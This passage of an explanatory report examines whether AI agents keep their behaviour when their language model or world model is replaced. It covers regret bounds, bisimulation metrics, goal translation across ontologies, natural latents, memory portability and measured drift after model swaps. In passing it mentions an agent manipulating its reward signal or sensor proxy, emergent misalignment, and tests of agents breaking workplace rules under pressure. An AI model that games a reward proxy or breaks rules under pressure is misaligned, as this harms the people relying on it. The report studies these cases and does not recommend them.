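With $p = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.068, so models recovered from two such agents differ by at most 0.14. But for a rare event with $p = 0.002$, the possible error is 0.0067, over three times the probability, so an agent could meet the condition while treating the event as impossible. This matters because a 0.2% chance of an expensive fraud was enough to change the shop's plan in an earlier example.

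Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. The shop's three-state problem fails this last condition, because the agent never leaves *closed*. They also prove that an agent which is optimal only for immediate results need not encode anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. The probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

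*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, as the shop's agent does. For random policies, $\delta$ must be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

Here, "contain a world model" means only that someone could reconstruct the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues emphasise that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also warns that the term is ambiguous, and that one can view even a plain policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

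### How much room the agents still have to differ

In the fraud example, two agents with a regret of at most 0.05 can choose differently only when the fraud rate is between 19% and 21%. Outside that range, one of the choices would have a regret above 0.05. This conclusion depends only on the regret limit, so the shop could rely on it without knowing anything about the agents' world models. It resembles the gap condition for planners.

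However, agents that perform equally well can choose different actions in a large share of states. In an example from Cifuentes, five states lie in a row, numbered from −2 to 2, and the agent can move left or right. Moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it is. At either end, a move outwards takes the agent to state 0. If the goal is to reach state 0 eventually, an agent that always moves inwards succeeds with certainty, and so does one that moves outwards at the ends and inwards elsewhere. These two agents choose opposite actions in two of the five states.

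If the agents are allowed a small regret, they can choose different actions in every state. In the same environment, let the goal be to reach either end and arrive in state 0 on the next step. Suppose moves left succeed 78% of the time and moves right succeed 80% of the time. An agent that always goes left achieves the goal with probability 78%, and one that always goes right achieves it with probability 80%. Both are within 5% of the best possible result, although they never choose the same action.

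Like a limit on average KL divergence, a limit on average regret allows large mistakes in rare situations. A wrong decision with a regret of 10 in one task out of 1,000 adds only 0.01 to the average.

Differences in goals are a bigger problem. Richens and Everitt keep the reward fixed, and Richens and colleagues state the goal explicitly. A language model has to infer what the shop wants from its instructions, and two models with the same knowledge may interpret them differently. One may take "keep customers happy" as a reason to send vouchers, while the other takes it to mean replying quickly. Emergent misalignment may be an extreme case, since training GPT-4o on insecure code probably left most of its general knowledge in place.

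The theorems therefore give good reason to expect that agents that pursue the same goal well under many conditions will agree on clear-cut decisions. But to apply the theorems, the shop would have to know that both agents have low regret across all those conditions. Ordinary tests can't establish this, for the same reason they can't establish agreement across those conditions.

### Telling a robust claim from a fortunate record

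Engineers of self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems limit their claims to an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions under which a system may run. Bensalem and colleagues propose the same for language-model agents. Before the agent acts, a separate check would confirm that current conditions are inside the domain. For a care robot, the conditions might include the lighting, the time of day and which rooms it may enter. The guarantees don't apply outside the domain, however capable the agent is. Keeping them valid as conditions gradually drift is an open problem.

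The shop can use this checklist to decide what kind of continuity it has. A claim is robust only for situations where it passes every line.

| Question | Robust claim | Fortunate record |
|---|---|---|
| What was compared? | A stated distance between the models, with a proven limit | Scores or answers on a set of examples |
| Where does the limit hold? | In every situation of a written range, including rare ones | On average, over the examples tested |
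| How does it reach new inputs? | Through a bound whose conditions someone has checked, such as a maximum density ratio | Through the hope that new inputs will be similar |
| Does it cover situations that the new agent creates? | Yes, by a stability condition or a limit that holds wherever the agent goes | No, because only the old agent's logs were replayed |
| Could a small difference switch an action? | No, because the action gap or margin is large enough | Unknown |
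| What happens outside the range? | A check detects it, and the shop stops relying on the claim | Nobody would notice |

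## What if the new model describes the world in different terms?

Most of the distances between world models in the earlier sections compare predictions made in the same state. If the new model divides the world into different states, these predictions can't be compared directly. The agent's goal can also lose its meaning, because its developers may have defined it with a variable that has no exact counterpart in the new model. Researchers have proposed ways to match states across models and to carry a goal over. A theorem also identifies variables that are guaranteed to translate, but its conditions are hard to meet outside small examples.

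Suppose the shop's old world model sorts customers into honest and dishonest. As in the earlier fraud example, the reward is 1 for refunding an honest customer, −4 for refunding a dishonest one and 0 for declining. A new, more accurate model replaces the honesty variable with two others, whether a claim is true and whether the customer believes it. Customers who make true claims and believe them are clearly the old honest ones, and those who knowingly make false claims are the dishonest ones. But some customers report a missing parcel in good faith when a neighbour has taken it in, and the old rewards don't cover these customers. TV and KL divergence are undefined here because they need two distributions over the same states. Value equivalence also requires both models to have the same states.

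### Matching states by what follows from them

Bisimulation, an idea from computer science, matches states by what follows from them and ignores their names. Two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) points out that this is too strict for models estimated from data. If two states lead to a reward with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501, they count as simply different.

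Ferns and colleagues therefore replace equivalence with a distance. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the following version, which it traces to their work of 2004:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a\Big(|R(s,a)-R(s',a)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|s',a)\big)\Big)$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, with $d$ itself as the distance between states. The definition is circular, since $d$ appears on both sides. But one can start with $d=0$ everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly, and because $\gamma$ is below 1 the results converge to a single answer. The optimal values of two states then differ by at most their distance:

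$$|V^*(s)-V^*(s')| \le d(s,s')$$

One can compare two models by putting their states in a single list and calculating the distances between them. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops a metric specifically for states in different decision problems.

In the shop's three-state problem, suppose the new model splits *informed* into *damaged* and *late*. Refunding earns 1 in *damaged* but only 0.95 in *late*, perhaps because some late parcels turn up after all. Declining still earns nothing. In *open*, both actions now lead to *damaged* with a probability of 60% and to *late* with a probability of 40%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distances are:

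| State in the old model | State in the new model | Distance | Difference in optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *informed* | *damaged* | 0 | 0 |
| *informed* | *late* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *open* | *open* | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The distance between the two *open* states comes entirely from the difference in what follows them. Changing a guaranteed *informed* into the 60/40 mixture means moving 40% of the probability a distance of 0.05. The average distance is therefore 0.02, which discounting reduces to 0.018. The value of *open* falls by exactly this amount, from 0.9 to 0.882.

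By the same argument, each action's value differs by at most $d$ between two matched states. If the gap in one of them exceeds $2d$, then by the gap condition the best action is the same in both. The gap in *informed* is 1, so the agent will still refund in *late*, but the tie in *open* again means there is no guarantee there.

The distance can be far too pessimistic because it takes the maximum over all actions, including bad ones no planner would choose. If declining in *late* loses 3, the distance between *informed* and *late* rises from 0.05 to 3, although the agent refunds in both states and the optimal values haven't changed. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes a version that uses only the actions a given policy takes. For a policy that always refunds, the distance is 0.05 again. But this version limits the difference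 in that policy's value only, so it can't show what a planner would choose with the new model.

A new model may also be coarser than the old one. Suppose it merges groups of states, averages their rewards and transition probabilities, and keeps every state within $\epsilon$ of a central state in its group. Ferns and colleagues showed that the value of a group then differs from the value of any state in it by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.2.

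Doubling the number of states multiplies the work of calculating the distances by more than 16, and Ferns and colleagues' own illustration used a grid of 25 cells. A variant based on TV was 100 to 10,000 times faster, but at high values of $\gamma$ it went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as the permitted distance increased. Later, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extended the theory to continuous states, and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extended it to tasks without discounting.

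All these metrics need a reward in both models. They can compare the reward for refunding a mistaken customer with the reward for refunding an honest one, but someone has to supply the reward for the mistaken customer first.

### Carrying a goal over to the new model

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. When a new ontology replaces it, the agent's goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its developers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, which may not refer to them at all.

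Developers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the agent's effect on the world. A sensor reading or reward signal is only a proxy for that effect, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

He proposes translating the goal instead. His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states, where actions change the state and states produce sensor readings, both with certain probabilities. Both models must have the same actions and sensors. A map $\phi$ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

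To find $\phi$, de Blanc also uses a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. For example, one can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the new state into old states, applying the action in the old model, and translating the result back. If $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the old and new transition probabilities for action $x$, written as matrices, then $\psi T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ contain the probabilities of the sensor readings, then $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. The full quantity to minimise is

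$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where $D$ adds up the KL divergences for all starting states. (De Blanc's printed formula has matrices of mismatched sizes in the sensor terms. This version follows his description in words.)

He tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its old model has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column shows what the same map would do with another goal, standing in the third of the four old cells.

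| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This is an easy case because the right end has its own sensor reading, so any good map has to match the two right ends. A goal defined by sensor readings would have led to the same behaviour. De Blanc also observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This holds for the two ends, but the middle cell of the new corridor maps back to itself with a probability of only 27.6%.

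The other goal is harder because old cell 3 was both the third from the left and the one next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different cells, and the map sends the agent to the one next to the right end. The old model doesn't show whether the developers wanted that.

The same difficulty arises with the shop's mistaken customers. If the map matches them to honest customers with probability $p$, refunding them is worth $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 80%. This probability would depend on how well each match predicts things like the customers' replies, not on whether the shop wants to refund people who have made an honest mistake. The method also gives every state the same weight, so a poor match in a state that matters greatly to the goal counts no more than one in a state that doesn't.

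De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presents it as a way to start work on the problem. He says it is computationally infeasible for large ontologies, and it doesn't cover continuous models or a change of sensors.

### When one concept splits into several

AI safety researchers use the term "model splintering" for cases where a more detailed model makes a concept or goal ambiguous. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the more accurate van der Waals equation distinguishes between them. Under the new equation, "a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure" is ambiguous because the gas could be nitrogen or oxygen.

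Suppose each situation $e$ in the new model refines one situation $q(e)$ in the old model. A new reward $R'$ carries over the old reward $R$ if $R'(e) = R(q(e))$ for every situation the old model covered. The reward splinters if two natural ways to carry it over differ in situations that can occur in the new model. In the shop, one new reward could be for refunding true claims and another for refunding sincere customers. These rewards match for customers who are clearly honest or dishonest, but differ for those who are sincere but mistaken.

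Extra detail in the new model is often harmless. If the model also records whether a customer writes from a phone or a laptop, the obvious way to carry the reward over is to ignore this. A shop reviewing a new model can therefore focus on the distinctions for which natural ways of carrying the reward over give different results.

The weak point of this account is the word "natural". If no customer called Zebedee has ever complained, a reward for refunding every true claim except those from Zebedees also fits all the old cases. Every reward would splinter unless versions like this are excluded, and nobody has a precise rule for excluding them. Preferring simple rewards helps, but which rewards count as simple depends on the variables in the new model.

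Splintering could still be useful as a warning. An agent could keep several plausible versions of its reward and, whenever these favour different actions, ask a person or choose a cautious action. The shop's agent would then refer mistaken customers to a human. This works only if the versions include the one people want, or at least one that favours a different action when the others favour a wrong one.

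A distribution shift can cause similar problems without any change of model. If mistaken customers became common, the old model would still classify each of them as honest or dishonest, perhaps badly. Replacing the model can splinter the reward even if the customers stay the same.

### Variables that are certain to translate

A shop could avoid some of this ambiguity by defining its goals with variables that any good replacement model must contain in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee this. The conditions apply to two models that assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents.

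In the shop, the observations might be a courier's inspection report and a customer's photo of the parcel. A latent mediates between these observations if they are independent once its value is known, so that it explains everything they have in common. A latent is redundant if either observation alone is enough to work out its value. A natural latent has both properties.

Suppose the old model's latent is *damaged*, and the report and the photo each show for certain whether the parcel was damaged but are otherwise unrelated. Then *damaged* is a natural latent. A new model might instead contain a detailed history of the forces on the parcel. If this history explains everything the report and the photo have in common, it must determine whether the parcel was damaged, since both of them show this. The shop can therefore restate "refund damaged parcels" in the new model's terms.

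The conditions are also necessary. A new model can use an exact copy of the report as its latent, because once the report is known, the photo can't reveal anything more about it. The model could also use a copy of the photo. So the old variable is certain to translate only if each observation alone determines it, which is what redundancy means. Honesty isn't redundant, because neither the report nor the photo shows what the customer believes.

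*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* points out that 1% of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose half of all parcels are damaged, and the courier's report is wrong 1% of the time. The report and the photo still share 0.92 bits of information, but only a constant can be worked out with certainty both from the report alone and from the photo alone. According to *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, mutual information measures how much two variables share, but doesn't show that any variable carries the shared information.

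Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove an approximate version. Let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about the old latent, in bits, that remains after seeing just one of the observations. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far the new latent falls short of making the observations independent. The uncertainty about the old latent, given the new one, is then at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

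In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The old latent is the more common result in the first batch, and the new one is the coin's bias. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common result in the first, mostly because of nearly fair coins. The bound is 0.12 bits, so someone who knows the bias can guess the more common result in the first batch with an error rate of at most 6%.

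This average is much less reassuring for rare events. A variable that is "yes" in 1% of cases has only 0.081 bits of uncertainty, so a new model could satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits while containing no information about that variable.

### Objections to natural latents

The theorem still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but only if the two models make the same predictions about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the researchers behind the theorem, shows that limiting the KL divergence between those predictions is not enough. For example, if a channel carrying a million-bit message works, its output is a copy of the input, and the message is a natural latent. If the channel is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, and the natural latent is empty because there is no relationship to explain.

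Suppose one agent is nearly certain that the channel works and the other is nearly certain that it is broken. Each gives the opposite case a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

How damaging this is depends on what counts as close. The total variation distance between the agents' predictions is almost 1, so a single use of the channel would almost certainly show which agent is right. One commenter doubts that this is a flaw, since a small amount of evidence can rightly change how someone understands a system. The researchers also found another way to construct the latents, by resampling each observation given the others. With this construction, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents disagree by only about 100 bits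 on average about what a given value implies. This construction has a general bound, but it weakens as the number of observations grows.

A more serious limitation is that many things people care about are not redundant in this sense. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* notes that typical sensor data often don't come close to determining such things. The shop's owner may care whether customers feel fairly treated, but their messages and later orders don't settle this. The theorem also assumes that the observations nearly determine the latents. A claimed proof that looser, partly random natural latents always imply latents of this kind has a fatal flaw, according to the authors' update to their post about the paper.

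Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Someone still has to find which part of the new model corresponds to *damaged*, and that may be very difficult in a large neural network.

### Notes written by one language model and read by another

An agent built on a language model often stores what it knows as text, which another model can read without mathematical translation. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray tested how well this works with two open models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 48 synthetic histories, each with 160 questions about facts, changes, contradictions and relationships. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

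Each model turned the histories into two kinds of memory. One was free-form notes with a size limit. The other was a set of facts in a fixed schema, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Both models then answered questions from both models' memories:

| Memory and replacement | Old model, its own memory | New model, the old model's memory | New model, its own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
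| Notes, Llama to Qwen | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Notes, Qwen to Llama | 47.2% | 47.5% | 37.6% |
| Fixed schema, Llama to Qwen | 84.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed schema, Qwen to Llama | 98.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Goyal and Ray compare the last two columns. Qwen did 13.28 percentage points worse with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama did 9.91 points better with Qwen's notes. With the fixed schema, the differences were +0.02 and −0.11 points. They had planned to test the hypothesis that inherited notes reduce performance by more than five points, averaged over both directions. The results did not support it, because the two large effects mostly cancelled out.

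The first two columns show the drift an operator would see. With notes, accuracy depended mainly on which model had written them, so it changed by only −3.7 or +0.3 points when the reader changed. With the fixed schema, accuracy depended on the reader and changed by about 14 points, even though the facts carried over almost perfectly. Portable memory therefore doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, and scores can stay similar after a replacement even when the new model is working from poor notes.

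Unfamiliar wording seems to have been a minor problem. About 80% of the accuracy lost with notes came from a model omitting or damaging facts when it wrote them. In a preliminary test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's notes were longer. Rewriting notes in the new model's style did not help, but this part of the experiment was incomplete.

Repair was also difficult because the notes were missing facts. When a model could use only the existing notes, it did not restore 90% of the new model's normal accuracy in any of the 48 histories. When the original histories were available, Qwen reached that target in 34 of the 48. Llama reached it in none, because it hit its output limit before finishing.

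Another experiment involved memory that really was in different terms. Many agents find relevant passages by comparing embeddings, and Goyal and Ray replaced the model that produced these with a newer version. Recalculating every embedding raised accuracy by 11.90 points, but recalculating only half raised it by 4.96. Old and new embeddings both had 1,024 entries, so the software compared them without reporting an error, even though corresponding entries had different meanings.

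These results support keeping important facts in a fixed format, retaining the original records where privacy rules allow, and testing the specific switch planned, from the old model to the new one. They are weaker evidence about formats in general, because Goyal and Ray designed the schema around the facts in their histories, and the models searched the schema differently from how they searched the notes. A real shop also needs to remember things the schema has no field for, such as why it made an exception for a customer.

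The test used only two small models, so it doesn't show how much loss to expect with larger ones, or whether two versions from the same supplier would be more compatible than Llama and Qwen. The histories were scripted and fitted within both models' context windows, unlike years of real correspondence. The questions tested only whether a model could recover facts, but two models could recover the same facts from a note and still disagree about whether they justify a refund.

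## What happens in practice when the language model under an agent is swapped?

Experiments on real replacements have found anything from no measurable change to large shifts in format, cost and willingness to answer. Average scores often move by only a few points even though many individual answers get better or worse. Keeping an agent's files the same preserves some of its behaviour, but how much depends on the new model.

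### One name, two versions

In 2023 OpenAI offered two versions of GPT-4 under the same name, one from March and one from June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave both versions the same prompts and found large differences:

| Test | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
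| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Passes a US medical exam question | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Writes code that works exactly as submitted | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Writes code that works once added text is removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answers a question correctly as part of an agent that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The two rows on code show how a format change can look like a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues submitted each answer unedited to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. The June version put extra quotation marks around its code, probably so that chat software would display it neatly, so LeetCode rejected it. With the added text removed, the June version solved more problems than the March one.

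The June version performed better in the agent. The agent used LangChain, a popular software framework that required the model to write each action in a set format. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a different format, so the program couldn't read it and returned an error message.

The result on prime numbers is more disputed. The March version usually worked through possible factors, as the prompt asked. The June version just gave an answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called almost every number composite (not prime), so it was right about half the time because half the numbers in the test were prime.

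*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the research, argues that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its ability had not. The original test contained only primes. When the critics tried composites, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and the March version got most of those right as well. These findings may be compatible, because the critics left out every composite with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the composites in the tested range have one. The March version may have recognised these easy composites and guessed on the hard ones.

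The critics agree that such drift matters, because a product built around a model's habits can break even if the model's abilities are intact. Random variation also doesn't explain all of the drift. Between the two versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers to opinion questions changed, far more than changed between repeated runs of either version.

### The same files under three models

These prompts contained no persona or memory files, which many operators rely on to keep an agent's behaviour stable. Kang and colleagues tested whether such files are enough, using 96 multiple-choice items from PACT, a benchmark about following workplace rules under pressure. The items are versions of 12 scenarios, each from a different regulated field. Each scenario appears with no pressure, with urgency, with a manager's demand, and with an argument that the rule doesn't apply. Half the items also include an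 explicit order to comply.

The persona described an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the memory recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. In each run, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it the scenario, and then challenged its choice. A separate language model judged whether the agent's final choice complied with the rules. There were 5,760 runs, with five repetitions for each combination of three models, four conditions and 96 items.

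| Model | Compliance without the persona and memory | Compliance with them |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |

With the files in place, replacing GLM with Gemma raised compliance by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.2. Replacing DeepSeek with Gemma raised it by 2.5 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 5.3. The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points, which was not significant. Running an unchanged agent again in a new session changed its compliance by at most 0.8 points.

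These effects are small. Each percentage comes from about 480 runs, so a 3.3-point difference is about 16 decisions. Kang and colleagues also did not correct for comparing several pairs, which raises the chance of a false positive. A standard correction for three comparisons would make the 2.5-point difference non-significant and the 3.3-point difference borderline, so the evidence that these models differ in compliance is suggestive at best.

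The test could also understate drift. Multiple-choice questions don't capture how an agent carries out a task, and all three models were close to full compliance, so there was little room for them to differ. Models with similar totals can also break the rules in different cases. GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. If they never broke them in the same case, they would differ in 11.7% of cases even though their totals are only 0.7 points apart.

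The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, with an interval of 3.3 to 8.7, but had no significant effect on the other two models. In another condition, the researchers told the agent in a note that its infrastructure had changed but its identity had not. The note made no significant difference to any model. The agents' promises to comply did not help detect drift, because they were just as firm without the persona and memory.

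### Gains and losses behind an average score

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for hidden changes in three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. The set included 500 questions on specialist knowledge, 100 olympiad maths problems, and 300 tasks with instructions that a program could check.

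Fifty attempts give a reasonable estimate of a model's success rate on a single question. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably better or worse only if this rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the answers between the two models, the procedure almost never found a change, so the real changes were not just noise. Five of their nine comparisons were:

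| Replacement | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Maths | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Maths | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

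In all nine comparisons, results improved on some questions and worsened on others. A developer who approved every replacement with a higher average score would have accepted reliably worse results on 4.4% to 8.3% of questions.

Asking each question only once is a poor way to find these losses. Xu and Wu picked one saved answer per question from each model and looked for negative flips, where a right answer had become wrong. This method found only 87 of the 202 reliable losses across the nine comparisons. It also found 88 other negative flips, including 26 on questions where the success rate had hardly changed and eight on questions where it had reliably improved.

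The 3.9-point loss on instructions came almost entirely from format. On the official checker's strict setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5. On the loose setting, which ignores certain differences in surface format, it scored only 0.04 points lower. Format had also caused drift three years earlier, with GPT-4's quotation marks. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program that needs an exact format would fail more often.

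GPT-5.5 also used about half as many tokens per maths problem as GPT-5.4, although it solved more of the problems.

Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, since a question that every model always answers correctly can't reveal a change. Changes would probably be less frequent on easier work. They also tested single questions without tools or memory, so their figures don't show how often a whole agent task would go wrong.

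### Can anyone predict which answers will get worse?

An operator who could identify the risky requests could keep sending them to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. They focused on five updates within the same model family and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, maths and coding.

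One possible sign of a negative flip, where the old model answered correctly and the new one does not, is the new model's confidence in its answer. Other signs compare the two models, for example by measuring the difference in the probabilities they assign to the same text, or the distance between their internal representations of it. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

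Negative flips were questions that the old model got right and the new model got wrong. The old model's low confidence was a useful sign of these flips on the main set of multiple-choice questions, where it scored between 0.74 and 0.84, but it scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on one set of coding problems. So negative flips were not simply questions that the old model had nearly got wrong.

The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, differences in likelihood and KL divergence between the models added useful information more often, though not for every update. Combining several of these comparisons rarely beat using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works for multiple choice because the answer is a single choice, whereas a program that the model writes fluently and confidently can fail because of an error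 in any line. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it directly. KL divergence also shows only that the models' probabilities differ, not which model is right.

These scores overstate how useful the signs are in practice, because they cover only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and an operator often doesn't know which those are. On the main multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on those questions, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. This is probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong, and the old model can't help with those.

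Sheng and Lu tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but also lost some of the new model's correct answers. Only one of the three cases they discuss in detail had a clear net gain, of about three more correct answers on 164 coding problems (1.8 percentage points). They also chose the risk signal after seeing the results, so an operator choosing in advance might do worse. Customers of a closed model can't compute most of these signals, because the calculations require internal activations or detailed token probabilities.

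### Replacing the model in the middle of a conversation

A service may switch models during a conversation, for instance when it upgrades or passes some requests to another supplier. The new model then has to continue from replies it didn't write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues measured the effect in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). They had one model write every reply except the last and another model write the last one. They tried every ordered pair of nine models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

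They used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In Multi-IF, the model receives new instructions in each of three turns and must satisfy all of them by the end. In CoQA, it answers ten questions about a passage. For both benchmarks, they compared the swapped conversations with ones that the second model had written from the start. The result therefore separates the effect of inheriting another model's history from any difference in ability between the two models.

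On Multi-IF, the effect ranged from −7.6 to +13.1 percentage points. GPT-5-nano, a small model, did 13.1 points better when it finished a conversation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun than when it wrote the whole conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse after GPT-5-nano's replies than after its own. Some of the gain may come from the benchmark's design, because a stronger model is more likely to have followed the earlier instructions correctly. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA. If the conversation history had no effect, chance alone would produce about four significant pairs on each benchmark.

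On CoQA, the passage stayed in view throughout, so the new model could have answered from it and ignored the earlier answers. But DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse when it took over from GPT-5-nano. It scored 0.730 on the last question, compared with 0.774 when it had answered every question itself. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Khraishi and colleagues think models sometimes treat earlier answers as settled and stay consistent with them instead of rereading the passage.

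GPT-5-nano on its own scored 0.689. Replacing it with DeepSeek before the last question therefore raised the score by 0.041, about half the 0.085 that separate tests of the two models would lead an operator to expect. (With only 200 conversations, these estimates are rough.)

Two numbers per model explain most of the variation between pairs, 70% on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. One measures how the conversations a model writes affect its successors, and the other measures how conversations written by other models affect it. A model's influence on its successors was fairly similar on the two benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation for its sensitivity to other models' conversations was only about 0.2, so a test on one kind of conversation is a poor guide to how a model will cope with another kind.

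In their work on agents that carry out several linked tasks, Choi and colleagues distinguish two ways the old model's history can affect the new model. The old model may have succeeded or failed at the earlier tasks, which gives its successor a better or worse starting point. Its history may also contain habits, such as a preference for a certain tool, that the new model copies. Correcting mistakes in the old notes would help with a bad starting point but do little to stop the new model from copying habits.

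### Tool use, cost and completed tasks

Most of these experiments scored answers or choices, but Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares an agent's performance on whole tasks. The agent was GitHub Copilot Chat, running on either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the newer Claude Sonnet 5. It did 12 software architecture tasks and three upgrades of existing code projects, each five times per model, for 150 runs in total.

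| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture tasks completed | 75% | 75% |
| Quality of architecture work | 90% | 78% |
| Average cost of an architecture run | $0.54 | $0.47 |
| Code upgrades completed | 60% | 100% |
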